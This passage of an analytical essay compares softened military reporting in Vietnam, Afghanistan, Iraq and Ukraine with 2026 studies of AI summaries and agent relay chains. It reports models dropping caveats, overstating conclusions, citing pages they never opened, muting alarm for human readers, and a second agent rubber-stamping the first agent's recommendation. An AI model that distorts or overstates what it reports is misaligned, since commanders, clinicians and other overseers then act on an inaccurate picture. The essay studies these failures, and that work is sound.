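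Some insiders, including Schroden, rejected the charge that American commanders had misled the public about the war. In *Analyzing Afghanistan*, he replied that he had just helped redesign ISAF's assessments and that Allen had done nothing to censor the results. He thought the command differed from its critics because it drew on wider experience and more comprehensive data. His account of Allen does not conflict with what he and Mushen wrote in 2014, since some commanders can shape assessments while others leave them alone. He was defending his own work, but he had also publicly criticized ISAF's assessments before Allen asked for his help.

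An independent assessment of the Afghan forces, required by Congress, tested the official optimism from outside the chain of command. CNA (2014) concluded that security would become more difficult after coalition troops left. The researchers expected the Taliban to take rural areas and surround important cities in 2015 and 2016, and then to fight on a larger scale. Members of the team later argued in War on the Rocks that the Taliban had done exactly this. They were judging their own forecast, but it was specific enough for others to check. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021.

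### British reporting from Iraq

Vandepeer takes the phrase "conspiracy of optimism" from a former Australian defence minister, who was complaining about officials' advice on new aircraft. He applies it to a military culture in which people report that things are going well without having agreed to deceive anyone. The British campaign in Iraq fits this description closely.

The Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016 on Britain's part in the war, found "a tendency to focus on the most positive interpretation of events". Senior people received negative reports from the ranks but treated them as isolated incidents. In late 2003 and early 2004, for example, British leaders did not recognize the growing number of attacks across Iraq as part of an insurgency that would affect their troops in the south. They wanted to hand over to Iraqi forces and withdraw, partly because British forces were also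 needed in Afghanistan.

In this case the wording of the reports mattered less than how the recipients put them together. Ten accurate reports of ten attacks will not convince a headquarters of a wider problem if it believes each attack has a local cause. When the prime minister, the foreign secretary and the chief of the defence staff visited Iraq, they all found the situation very different from what their briefings had described. The visits gave them a second source of information, but ministers could not travel there every week.

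### Claims of captured ground in Ukraine

In Ukraine, drones film much of the front and soldiers on both sides post videos, so outsiders can sometimes check within days whether an army holds a village it claims. But they can rarely see the internal reports behind the claim.

In November 2024, Russia replaced General Gennady Anashkin, who commanded its southern group of forces. Russian military bloggers, some of whom have contacts in the units, linked his removal to false reports that his troops had captured villages near Siversk, in the Donetsk region. Russians call this taking a village "on credit". The bloggers said that commanders then ordered poorly prepared assaults to make the reports true, and that soldiers died as a result. The Russian defence ministry did not publicly confirm this explanation, and a Russian news outlet's source described the change as a routine rotation. If the bloggers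 were right, the false claims began in the field command, and its superiors eventually punished its commander for them.

A year later, on 20 November 2025, Russia's chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, told President Vladimir Putin that Russian troops had taken the city of Kupiansk. The Ukrainian military denied it. On 12 December, President Volodymyr Zelensky published a video of himself beside the sign at the entrance to the city. The video is good evidence that Russia did not securely control Kupiansk, though it does not establish who held each district. It also does not show whether Gerasimov had received a false report or embellished an accurate one.

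Ukrainian reports have faced similar doubts. DeepState, a Ukrainian group that maps the front with the help of contacts in the army, has often marked villages as lost before the General Staff acknowledged it. A brigade may have hidden the loss from its superiors, or the General Staff may have known and stayed silent to protect an operation or morale. The map doesn't show which happened. Criminal cases against commanders are not clear evidence of false reporting either. In January 2025, Ukrainian investigators detained two generals and a colonel over Russia's advance in the Kharkiv region, but accused them mainly of failing to organize the defence.

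### Pressure, softening or honest disagreement

The Vietnam documents contain a few large changes rather than the many small ones that would be expected if every headquarters softened its reports a little, as in the model of accumulating losses. Vann, Porter and the Army's Pacific command all passed on the bad news from Ap Bac, but the account changed when it reached the general whose programme it called into question. In 1967 and in Afghanistan, the change also came near the top, where a report could affect public or political support for the war.

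This pattern may partly reflect which documents survive. Archivists keep a general's cables to Washington more carefully than a district official's figures, and small changes are easy to miss. The South Vietnamese officials who adjusted their statistics softened the news before any American saw it. Low-level softening was therefore probably more common than it appears from the archives.

Explicit orders to soften a report are rare in these records. McChristian's testimony comes closest to describing one, and General Westmoreland disputed it. But superiors can apply pressure without giving an order. McCone told his staff to consult people whose answers were predictable. Westmoreland urged his field advisers to stress the positive, which they could do without writing anything false.

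Some of the disagreement was honest. In September 1963, Marine General Victor Krulak and the diplomat Joseph Mendenhall briefed Kennedy together after a trip to Vietnam. Krulak thought the war was going well, and Mendenhall was so much more pessimistic that Kennedy asked whether they had visited the same country. Krulak had believed in progress for months, and nothing in Ford's account suggests he privately thought otherwise.

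Comparing what the same person told different audiences can help separate sincere optimism from softening. Harkins told Felt that the South Vietnamese had missed a chance at Ap Bac, but publicly denied that they had been defeated. Abrams's cable discussed how the press would react as well as who counted as a soldier. These documents are better evidence of softening than a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

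### Why lost wars are a biased sample

In the cases here, higher headquarters were almost always more hopeful than the units below them. If they were making honest mistakes, they should sometimes have been gloomier, so the pattern suggests bias. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because investigators seldom open the files of a campaign that went well or look for a general whose pessimism proved wrong.

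Mushen and Schroden found the same pattern within the military, where demand for assessments rose when progress was hard to see and fell in Iraq once violence dropped in 2008. Critics therefore had the most reason to study reporting when a war was going badly.

Suppose armies win 50 campaigns and lose 50, and commanders send up overly hopeful reports in 40 of the victories and 40 of the defeats. Such reports are equally common in both, but someone who studies only the defeats will find them in 80 percent of cases and may conclude that hopeful reporting helped cause the losses.

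Vandepeer offers two successful operations for comparison. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, General Dwight Eisenhower invited criticism from officers of every rank, including the fighter pilots who would support the invasion. In 1982, Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands surprised the British government, which then realistically assessed how hard it would be to retake the islands. Both examples suggest that candour helps, but Vandepeer chose them because they ended well, and they concern planning a single operation more than years of routine progress reports.

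A fair test would draw reports at random from won and lost campaigns and compare each with the best evidence of what had happened. Until someone does this, the cases are not enough to establish how common softening is or how often it contributes to defeat. They are better evidence of where a particular report changed, because Vann's and Harkins's accounts of Ap Bac differ regardless of who won the war.

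## What one AI summary does to bad news

Researchers can change one detail in a text and compare a language model's summaries before and after, much as a historian might want to compare reports on the battle of Ap Bac by different generals. They can also check thousands of AI summaries against their sources. The texts in these studies included hospital records, evidence to Parliament, scientific papers and news articles, but no military reports. The task was still often similar to a battalion staff's, because the model had to condense other people's accounts for a reader who might never see the originals.

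A summary can lose bad news in four ways even if nothing in it is invented. The driver's opinion and the plea for ammunition in the examples below come from parts of B Company's 200-word report not shown earlier.

| Loss | What B Company reported | What an AI summary might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted item | Last night's resupply did not get through | Nothing about last night |
| Dropped caveat | One driver thinks the road is clear | The road is clear |
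| Reduced severity | Machine-gun ammunition is critically low | Ammunition is low |
| Flattened tone | "For God's sake send ammunition" | The company requests ammunition |

Severity is how bad the facts are, and tone is how strongly the writer feels about them. A summary that reports ammunition at 30 percent keeps the severity even if it leaves out the writer's plea.

Dropping a caveat can make a report look better or worse. If the summary doesn't mention the driver, the good news about the road seems more certain than it is. But the company commander's warning was conditional ("if they attack tonight the way they did last night"), and a summary that left out the condition would be more alarming than the original.

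### Omitted items

AI summaries of hospital records can contain far more omissions than inventions. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements. The gap was smaller in emergency department summaries by GPT-4, an older model, where 47 percent of summaries had omissions and 42 percent had inventions.

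Lin and colleagues trained a system on 5,000 hospital stays to recognize which sentences in the notes doctors tend to cover in their own summaries. It then flagged any such sentences missing from an AI summary. The researchers tested it on 25 summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and showed two doctors its top ten candidate omissions for each. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, whereas the clinicians in the evaluation of 147 summaries had found about one omission in every three summaries. The two studies used summaries from different systems, but part of the gap probably reflects how thoroughly the reviewers searched.

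Omissions are harder to find than invented facts because an omission leaves nothing in the summary to check. An officer can look for invented facts by verifying the 200 words of a battalion's summary. To find omissions, the officer must read all 1,000 words of the company reports and decide what mattered, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

A second AI model may not be much help in catching omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested models on clinical notes in which a fact had been removed (293 cases) or one had been added or altered (202 cases). The models were much worse at noticing the removals.

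None of these counts shows that models favour good news. Doctors also leave out most of a patient's notes. In the 5,000 hospital stays, 64 percent of the sentences in the notes had no connection to anything in the doctor's own summary. Omission rates are evidence that summaries filter information, but not that they soften it, and hospital records contain little good news to compare with the bad.

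### Dropped caveats

In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), Xie, Zhang and colleagues tested how well models handle material from subordinates. Their test, RI-Bench, puts an AI agent (a language model that can take steps such as opening and searching files) in a senior role. One of its three tasks measures what happens to caveats.

This task used 120 real inquiries by committees of the UK Parliament, which collect written evidence from witnesses and then publish a report. For each inquiry, the researchers chose one factual claim from each of two witnesses on opposite sides. They rewrote the claims so that each included two caveats, such as a small sample, a limited region or a provisional result. The agent, acting as committee chair, had to read every submission and write the report. The researchers counted how many of the claims it cited had lost both caveats.

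Each model did the task twice, once with only its role and the assignment, and once with a list of duties as well. The chair's duties included using evidence from all witnesses and separating uncertain or contested evidence from established findings.

| Model | Cited claims that lost both caveats | With duties listed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44% | 26% |
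| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 48% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 60% | 61% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65% | 42% |
| All eight | 47% | 33% |

The problem occurs in recent models, and more capable ones did not reliably do better. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight on an independent index of general ability but lost caveats more often than five of the others.

The percentages also understate the loss, because a claim that kept one of its two caveats counted as a success. Without the list of duties, the agents cited only 46 percent of the claims, and 53 percent of those kept a caveat, so about a quarter of all the claims reached the report with at least one caveat. Leaving a claim out can be reasonable when a chair has many submissions to cover, but a reader of the report would not know that the claim existed.

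The list of duties helped most models, though not the best one or Qwen. It also led the agents to cite more of the claims, 55 percent instead of 46, so part of the improvement could have come from citing different ones. Xie and colleagues checked this using only the 723 claims that the agents cited both with and without the list. The share of these that lost their caveats fell from 46 to 33 percent. With the list, the agents restored caveats to 139 claims and dropped them from 51 others.

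Three annotators checked a sample of 200 claims. By majority vote, 47 percent of the cited claims had lost both caveats, the same as the automatic count, but the individual annotators' figures ranged from 14 to 85 percent. Because the annotators disagreed so widely, the results are weak evidence of how often any model loses a caveat, though they are good evidence that some models keep caveats better than others.

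A second study with recent models found a similar problem in research reports. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett tested seven AI systems that search for sources and write long reports from them. They scored each main conclusion against the evidence in its sources. For every system, on every set of questions, at least 22 percent of the conclusions were materially too strong for the evidence. The share was 25 to 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45 to 54 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research. Some conclusions turned a result from one setting into a general rule, and others presented a question as settled when the evidence was mixed.

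These systems often cited pages they had not opened. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited and relied on search excerpts for the rest. Singha Roy and colleagues ran a follow-up that is closer to the military case, because a model that summarizes sitreps would have the full text. They gave two models the complete documents and turned off web search. Luna's share of overstated conclusions fell only from 29 to 23 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 61 to 51 percent. These figures depend on an AI judge. A human annotator agreed with 62 percent of the judge's findings that a claim was materially overstated, and the judge's scores matched that annotator's about as often as a second annotator's did.

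People drop caveats too, but apparently less often. Singha Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Peters and Chin-Yee examined ten models' summaries of scientific texts, about 4,900 in all. The AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to generalize too broadly.

One possible reason is that models interpret general statements more broadly than the writers may have intended, as *Generics in science communication* (2026) found. "Companies are short of ammunition" could mean two companies or all five, and a model that interprets it as all five will leave out the limit. Models may also have learned to sound decisive. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models prioritized being helpful and decisive, and so used few words that express doubt.

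### One detailed warning among routine reports

A battalion that hears from five companies may get four routine reports and one detailed warning. RI-Bench includes a comparable situation, based on how a machine-learning conference chooses papers. An area chair reads a paper's reviews and recommends a decision, and a program chair makes the final one.

The researchers took 118 papers that the conference had accepted or rejected and gave each four new reviews. Three were vague and argued against the conference's real decision, while the fourth was specific and supported it. One agent, acting as area chair, made a recommendation. A second agent, acting as program chair, received that recommendation along with the paper and all the reviews.

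The final decision followed the vague majority in 48 percent of cases, ranging from 20 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 71 percent for GLM-5.3. The reviews accounted for only about 17 percentage points of this, because agents that saw the paper without any reviews still disagreed with the conference 31 percent of the time. The conference could also have been wrong about some papers. When the researchers listed the agents' duties, including a duty to weigh arguments instead of counting votes, the share fell to 28 percent.

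The second agent corrected very little, making the decision the first had recommended in 933 of 944 cases. Even when instructed to overrule recommendations that merely counted votes, it agreed in 891 of 939. It had everything it needed to reach its own view, as a brigade would if battalion attached the original company reports to its summary. Each case involved a single handover between two agents, and a longer chain could behave differently.

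The agents did much better with plain errors of fact. In RI-Bench's third task, an agent judged 120 US Supreme Court cases. The researchers added a false statement about the case's history, usually about the lower court's decision, to one side's argument. The correct version was in the record. Only 2.9 percent of the rulings repeated the error, although the models may have remembered some of these well-known cases from their training. A false ammunition figure that the model can check against another document may therefore be less dangerous than a missing caveat.

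### Reduced severity

A radiology report records what a scan shows and how serious it is. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026), Paschali, Aali and colleagues tested whether AI summaries of such reports change when the reports do. They replaced terms from a list of 247 with others that altered the meaning, such as "severe" in place of "mild" or "small" in place of "substantial". Six models then wrote summaries for patients from the original and edited versions of 300 reports.

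The two strongest models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both from 2025), followed changes to the name of a disease better than changes to its severity, certainty or location.

| Type of word changed | Missed by GPT-5-mini | Missed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 8% | 12% |
| Severity and other descriptions | 21% | 24% |
| Certainty | 22% | 20% |
| Part of the body | 24% | 27% |

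In one report, the researchers changed "mild" swelling of the lymph nodes near the right lung to "marked". Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the patient had "enlarged lymph nodes near your right lung". The sentence is true, and the AI judge in the study rated it factually faithful, but it would fit the mild case equally well. Similarly, "B Company is low on ammunition" could describe a company with 45 percent of its supply or one with 5 percent.

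The model in this example left out how severe the case was, rather than replacing a strong word with a mild one. That omission can make a severe case look better or a mild one look worse. The miss rates combine worsening and improvement, so they don't show which the models were more likely to miss.

Patients are a special audience, and one of the study's two prompts asked for summaries that avoided needless alarm and were reassuring where appropriate. That instruction is unlikely to explain the results, because the other prompt asked only for a patient-friendly summary, and the choice of prompt made little difference on average. The lymph node example came from the simpler prompt.

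The miss rates may be too high, because Paschali and colleagues relied on another model, GPT-5, to list the changes between summaries. Any change GPT-5 failed to list was counted as a miss by the summarizing model. GPT-5's ratings agreed with those of two radiologists about as well as the radiologists' ratings agreed with each other, which was only moderately.

An AI summary may be more likely to keep a figure such as "30 percent" than a phrase such as "critically low". When the researchers used a different AI judge, measurements were among the details that the models missed least.

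### Flattened tone

Several web browsers can now summarize the page a user is reading. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias and Negative Affect* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) tested this feature in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. In February and March 2026, the researchers collected each browser's summaries of 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets. They used software to rate the negativity, anger and fear in the articles and the summaries.

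| Feeling | Articles with it whose summaries had less | Articles without it whose summaries had some |
|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

About half the articles were negative, so each browser removed negativity from roughly 2,350 articles and added it to about 620. The labelling software made some mistakes; in a check of 25 articles and their summaries, it agreed with people on negativity 85 percent of the time. Such errors would create false shifts in both directions and are unlikely to explain why shifts away from negativity were almost four times as common as shifts toward it.

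The summaries changed the tone without getting many facts wrong. On average, the source article supported 83 percent of the sentences in a summary and contradicted only 2.5 percent. A staff officer who checked a summary of B Company's report for factual errors might approve it without noticing that the urgency was gone. A calmer tone can improve a newspaper article, where anger may reflect only the writer's politics, but alarm in a sitrep can be the best evidence of how the commander on the spot judges the figures.

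Xia and colleagues also looked at why some summaries were more negative than their sources. They read 159 neutral articles for which all three browsers had produced negative summaries. The summaries usually moved the criticism to the front and dropped most of the context that had softened it, and they made fear more prominent in much the same way. One article spent 20 paragraphs, with quotations from both sides, explaining why some promised government payments were unlikely. The summaries opened by stating that the payments would almost certainly never come.

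The order of events could have the same effect. An article about a fire began with the news that firefighters had brought it under control. The summaries began with the outbreak, and the fear rating went up. A model could alarm a brigade by describing an attack on B Company in the order it happened and leaving the successful defence to the last line.

The browsers were more likely to neutralize negative articles about war in Ukraine and the Middle East than those in a mixed group of other topics. But in coverage of the Middle East, they added fear to 20 percent of the articles that had none and reduced it in 18 percent of those that had some, which is not a significant difference.

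### Why training may favour a neutral tone

AI companies train their models to write text that people rate highly. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of summaries and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices so that it can score new summaries. The company then adjusts the first model to write summaries that score higher, with a penalty if its output differs too much from that of its earlier version.

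Neutral wording can win these comparisons even if few people like it best. Suppose ten raters compare a blunt, a neutral and a hopeful summary of B Company's report. Four like the blunt one best and the hopeful one least, four rank them in the opposite order, and two like the neutral one best. The neutral summary then beats each of the others by six votes to four. The reward model learns to give neutral wording the highest score, although only two of the ten raters liked it best. The raters also judge how a summary reads without ever finding out whether the company lost the hill.

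*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) provides some direct evidence for this effect. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues trained two models with human feedback and measured how positive or negative their summaries were. The scores varied 30 to 40 percent less than before this training, meaning that more summaries were close to neutral. Human readers also found the summaries written after training more neutral. A second training method, which uses people's choices without a separate reward model, reduced the variation by 25 to 30 percent.

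Krasitskii and colleagues mainly blame the penalty for moving away from the earlier version, but this part of their argument is doubtful. The earlier version was more expressive, so a stronger penalty should have preserved feeling. Instead, when they made the penalty four times as strong, the variation fell from 0.184 to 0.073. They suggest that the penalty suppresses rare words, but that does not explain why it would suppress words that the earlier version used more.

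They also attribute about 82 percent of the effect to the penalty, which seems to misread their own results. Of the penalty's influence on emotional words, 82 percent discouraged the words and 18 percent encouraged them. For the reward model, the split was 58 to 42. These percentages are not shares of the total effect, so the experiment does not establish which part of the training was responsible.

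The experiment is reasonable evidence that training on human preferences can flatten tone. But the two models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, are small and old by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show how much the training flattens tone in the models that staff officers use. The instructions that companies build into their products may also flatten tone. Edge described its summary as "neutral" instead of "concise" in 3.5 percent of cases, which hints at such an instruction.

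### Good news or the middle of the scale

A model biased toward good news would make every report look better, while one biased toward the middle of the scale would make bad reports look better and good reports look worse. The browser results on negativity fit both patterns, because the software only sorted texts into negative and not negative. To tell the two apart, researchers have to check how summaries change good reports.

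The same browsers toned down praise at least as often as criticism. They gave neutral summaries to 41 percent of the articles that favoured Republicans and 23 percent of those that were hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were 35 and 33 percent. Xia and colleagues suggest that praise is easier to neutralize because it often comes from the framing, while criticism tends to be about something a politician did. If so, a summary should be more likely to keep a report of a failed resupply run than a remark about high morale.

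RI-Bench found no general preference for good news either. Without a list of duties, the agents followed a vague majority of favourable reviews on 46 percent of the papers that the conference had rejected, and a vague majority of unfavourable reviews on 50 percent of those it had accepted. Individual models did lean one way or the other. GPT-5.6 Luna was much more likely to reject a good paper than to accept a bad one, and GLM-5.3 leaned towards acceptance.

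Older and smaller models show a similar pattern. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them on product reviews and news interviews. With product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, in 6 to 21 percent of the summaries. With news, 9 to 13 percent went from negative to neutral, but 7 to 9 percent went from neutral to negative. Fewer than 1 percent went from negative to positive. In *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, Llama 3.1 made 335 texts less positive and 211 more positive, and on average moved them slightly towards neutral.

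On this evidence, models tend to favour a neutral tone and do not generally favour good news. But dropping caveats makes claims stronger, so an AI summary can be both calmer and more confident than its source. "The road is clear, and B Company's position remains under pressure" has both faults.

A commander who wants to correct for the bias needs to know which kind it is. Suppose each company's situation has a true score from −10 (a disaster) to +10 (a great success). One model moves every score halfway to zero, and another adds 4 points to each.

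| Company | True score | Moved halfway to zero | Raised by 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| B Company, about to lose its hill | −8 | −4 | −4 |
| A company with a quiet day | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| A company that has taken its objective | +6 | +3 | +10 |

Both models soften B Company's report by the same amount, and a commander who sends help only to companies below −5 would send none in either case. But a commander who is used to optimistic staffs and subtracts 4 points from every score would get the right answer only with the second model. With the first, the quiet company would appear to be in trouble, and the successful one would seem to have had a slightly bad day. The commander would need to double the first model's scores to correct them, but this would also double any errors, and it is impossible if the summary left out the degree, as it did with the patient's lymph nodes.

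The first model moves every score towards zero, so its effect on the overall picture depends on how the war is going. When most companies are in trouble, it makes the whole front look better, as an optimistic staff would. When most are succeeding, it makes the front look worse, and a commander might hold back an attack that would have worked.

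## What happens when machines report to machines

An army that used AI to summarize reports at every headquarters from battalion to corps would have a chain of four models, each working from the previous one's summary. Several research teams have built such chains, mostly with civilian texts and many more steps. Other teams have tested AI agents that must report on their own work, including what may be their own failures.

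### A hundred relays of a news article

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed each text through 100 separate chains of 100 steps, using Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash model throughout. At each step, a fresh copy of the model received only the latest message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. After the hundredth step, one more copy was instructed to share the result with a human reader.

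Their first text was an invented 195-word article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries for $4.7 million. They tracked 26 items in it, including names, figures, quotations and expressions of doubt. On average, about nine items were left at the end, when the article had shrunk to about 50 words. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps.

The model dropped some kinds of item early and kept others nearly every time. A constant rate of loss would not produce this pattern, because a chain that lost two-thirds of its items in 20 steps would keep about 95 percent at each step and have almost nothing left after 100. The city's name survived in every chain, and the sum of money also lasted well. Half of the hedges disappeared at the first step, and half of the quotations and percentages within three. The four steps in an army's chain would fall within this period of heavy loss.

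Only two of the 26 items were hedges, so this is weak evidence about caveats in general. But it is consistent with RI-Bench, in which agents often dropped witnesses' caveats in a single step.

The article also contained a warning from a councilman, who voted against the plan because he expected it to run late and over budget. Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people, gave them either the original article or a relayed version, and asked four factual questions. People who read the original answered 81 percent correctly, and the others 42 percent. Of those who read a relayed version, 88 percent knew how many residents supported the plan, but only 1 percent could identify the councilman and only 2 percent knew how many jobs the plan would create. The model seems to have kept the headline and dropped details both for and against the plan, rather than favouring good news.

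A second experiment used ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners. All contained the same facts, but the wording ranged from "remains speculative" to "mathematical fact". On a scale from 0 (very hesitant) to 10 (absolutely certain), an AI judge scored the originals between 2.4 and 7.2. Relaying made the cautious versions more confident and the confident ones more cautious. After 100 steps, all ten versions averaged close to 4.4, and the highest and lowest were 0.6 points apart.

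Readers found the relayed versions more credible than the originals, whether the originals were hesitant or assertive. If the same happens to military reports, one company commander's firm forecast and another's guess could reach the general in almost the same tone, and the general might trust both more than the originals deserved. The researchers scored certainty only at every tenth step, so the experiment doesn't show how much a chain of four would change it.

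Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested how well arguments survive when the model relays several together. They wrote four arguments about letting a controversial speaker appear at a university and four about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes. Half were of a kind that people find persuasive, and half were weaker but still valid. When the model relayed the arguments on each issue together instead of alone, the weak ones lost an extra 15 percentage points of their content and the strong ones only 3. With eight arguments in all, the difference between weak and strong was not statistically significant. Still, it is a reason to suspect that a company's faint early warning could survive when relayed alone but disappear from a battalion summary. Arguments for and against the proposals survived about equally well.

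### The step addressed to a human reader

The most relevant result for bad news comes from five social media posts about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, each expressing a different emotion. An AI judge then named the main emotion in each relayed version.

| Emotion in the original post | Still the main emotion after 10 relays | After 100 relays | After the step for a human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
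| Anxiety | 100% | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 99% | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 100% | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 16% | 4% | 1% |

Anxiety and anger were almost unchanged after 100 relays between machines. Then a single step addressed to a human reader turned 55 percent of the anxious posts and 37 percent of the angry ones into hopeful ones, but did not reduce joy. In the library article, the same step barely changed the number of facts (8.8 instead of 8.7), so an officer who checked only the facts might not notice such a shift in mood.

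The new instruction probably caused the change. Length cannot explain it, because anxiety had lost only 4 points in the previous 100 steps and lost 69 in this one. Besides adding a mention of a human, the new instruction asked for "one version" and no longer asked for the important parts. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the model, which was trained to be helpful, treated being positive as part of being helpful. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The web browsers in Xia and colleagues' study, which also write for people, often reduced anger too.

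The percentages exaggerate how much of the emotion remained after the relays, because anxious posts could still count as anxious after becoming milder. On a scale from 0 to 5, the hope in these posts rose from 0.2 to 1.5 over the 100 relays. In a separate test, the emotional intensity of a very excited post fell from 6.8 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale.

They may also exaggerate the shift to hope. The judge had to choose one of five emotions, with no "neutral" option, so a calm post about a new job might have counted as hopeful. A separate score for how positive each post was, from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral, helps to check this. The final step raised the anxious posts from below 3 to 5.1, which is clearly positive. It raised the angry ones from 2.2 to only 3.7, so many of these probably became neutral rather than hopeful.

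The experiment used one model and one post for each emotion. Running the same post 100 times shows that the model treats that post consistently, but the results might differ for another anxious text. A model may also write more reassuringly to a frightened person moving to a new city than to a general about a company short of ammunition. Ghafouri and Ferrara did not test the human-reader instruction on an original post, so the effect of one such step on a fresh report is unknown.

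The result still matters for armies because every chain of command ends with a human reader. If the models at battalion, brigade and division wrote only for the next model, B Company's alarm might reach corps but be lost in the general's briefing. The alarm could fade at all four headquarters if an officer read the summary at each one, because every model would then be writing for a human.

### Why other chains gave different results

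In an earlier experiment, a model was more likely to keep bad news than good news. For *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) asked the version of ChatGPT available in January 2023 to shorten a story, then to shorten its own summary, and then to shorten the result again. One story was about a woman flying to Australia who sat near a man with a nasty cold but also got a seat in business class. The model kept more of the negative details than the positive ones, by about 12 percentage points. When the story mentioned a man taking an old woman's bag, the model usually described him as stealing it rather than helping her.

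The preference was much stronger for threats. In a set of statements about running shoes, the model kept the warning that the shoes could cause sprained ankles and dropped less serious complaints, such as a possible smell. People in earlier experiments had shown the same preferences. Acerbi and Stubbersfield think the model learned these preferences from human writing, where threats and other bad news are common because people like to pass them on.

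Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which details survived, while Ghafouri and Ferrara's judge rated the mood of the whole text. A summary can keep the sprained ankle and still sound cheerful. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* points to this possibility. In that study, 1,068 people rated the emotions in retellings, and the emotions in ChatGPT's versions stayed stable. The researchers suggest the model may have kept negative details while adding new material that balanced them.

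The kind of text could also matter. Trouble drives the plot of a story, so there would be little to summarize without the cold or the thief. The worst news in a routine sitrep may be one figure among many, which could make it easier to leave out.

Instructions have a clearer effect, because researchers have varied them while keeping the texts and models the same. For *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues ran chains of 50 steps with six models and three instructions. The mix of positive and negative texts stayed much the same when models were told to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, but the texts became more positive when models were told to continue the text or take inspiration from it. Rude and abusive language soon disappeared under all three instructions.

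Perez and colleagues describe this drift with a straight line that predicts a text's score at the end of a chain from its score at the start:

final score = *I* + *s* × initial score

If *s* is between −1 and 1, each further chain moves the text's score closer to *I* / (1 − *s*), whatever the score was at the start. The researchers call this point an attractor, and its pull is stronger when *s* is closer to zero. For example, on a scale from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), if *I* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.5, the attractor is 0.4. A bleak report that starts at −0.8 rises to −0.2 after one chain and 0.1 after two, while a cheerful one that starts at 0.8 falls to 0.6 and then 0.5. Looser instructions produced a stronger pull, so asking a model to "write something for the general based on this" is riskier than asking for the same meaning in fewer words.

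Some of the difference may also come from comparing older and newer models. Perez and colleagues found that the attractor for positivity depended on the model, and companies changed their training a great deal between the ChatGPT of January 2023 and Gemini 3.0 Flash. But nobody has run the same texts and instructions through both, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models.

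Relaying can also change facts instead of dropping them. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One text began with a lorry driver fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing £50,000 car. When the second language was Thai, the text had a bus receiving the fine by the tenth round, and by the fiftieth the fine had become compensation. Factual accuracy fell about five times as fast through Thai as through French. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which did most of the translation, are far behind current systems. The researchers did not measure tone, so their results are weak evidence about softening, but they matter for coalitions whose units report in different languages.

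### Certainty at a single handover

Certainty does not always drift towards the middle. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a task with only two steps. One copy of a model received a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and a position on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. It wrote an argument for that position. A second copy read the argument and had to work out the position.

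Moderate views often came out as extreme ones. With GPT-5.4, the second copy correctly identified strong agreement more than 99 percent of the time, but ordinary agreement only 15 percent. Across all five positions, no model got more than 70 percent right with the standard instructions, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

The task probably explains the contrast with the sweetener texts. A model that has to argue for a position collects reasons on one side, which can easily sound like strong conviction, whereas Gemini had an existing text to pass on. When a battalion officer who is fairly confident of holding a hill asks a model to write up the reasons, the request is closer to the debating task. The brigade's model might then report that the battalion is certain.

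A handover can also remove doubt because the next system has nowhere to record it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that an agent may have conflicting evidence but must pass on a single answer, query or field. For example, a battalion's agent might find one message that puts B Company's ammunition at 30 percent and another that puts it at 50. If the report form accepts only one number, brigade sees one figure and no sign of the conflict. Structured systems such as ODIN could have this problem even if every number in them came from a real message.

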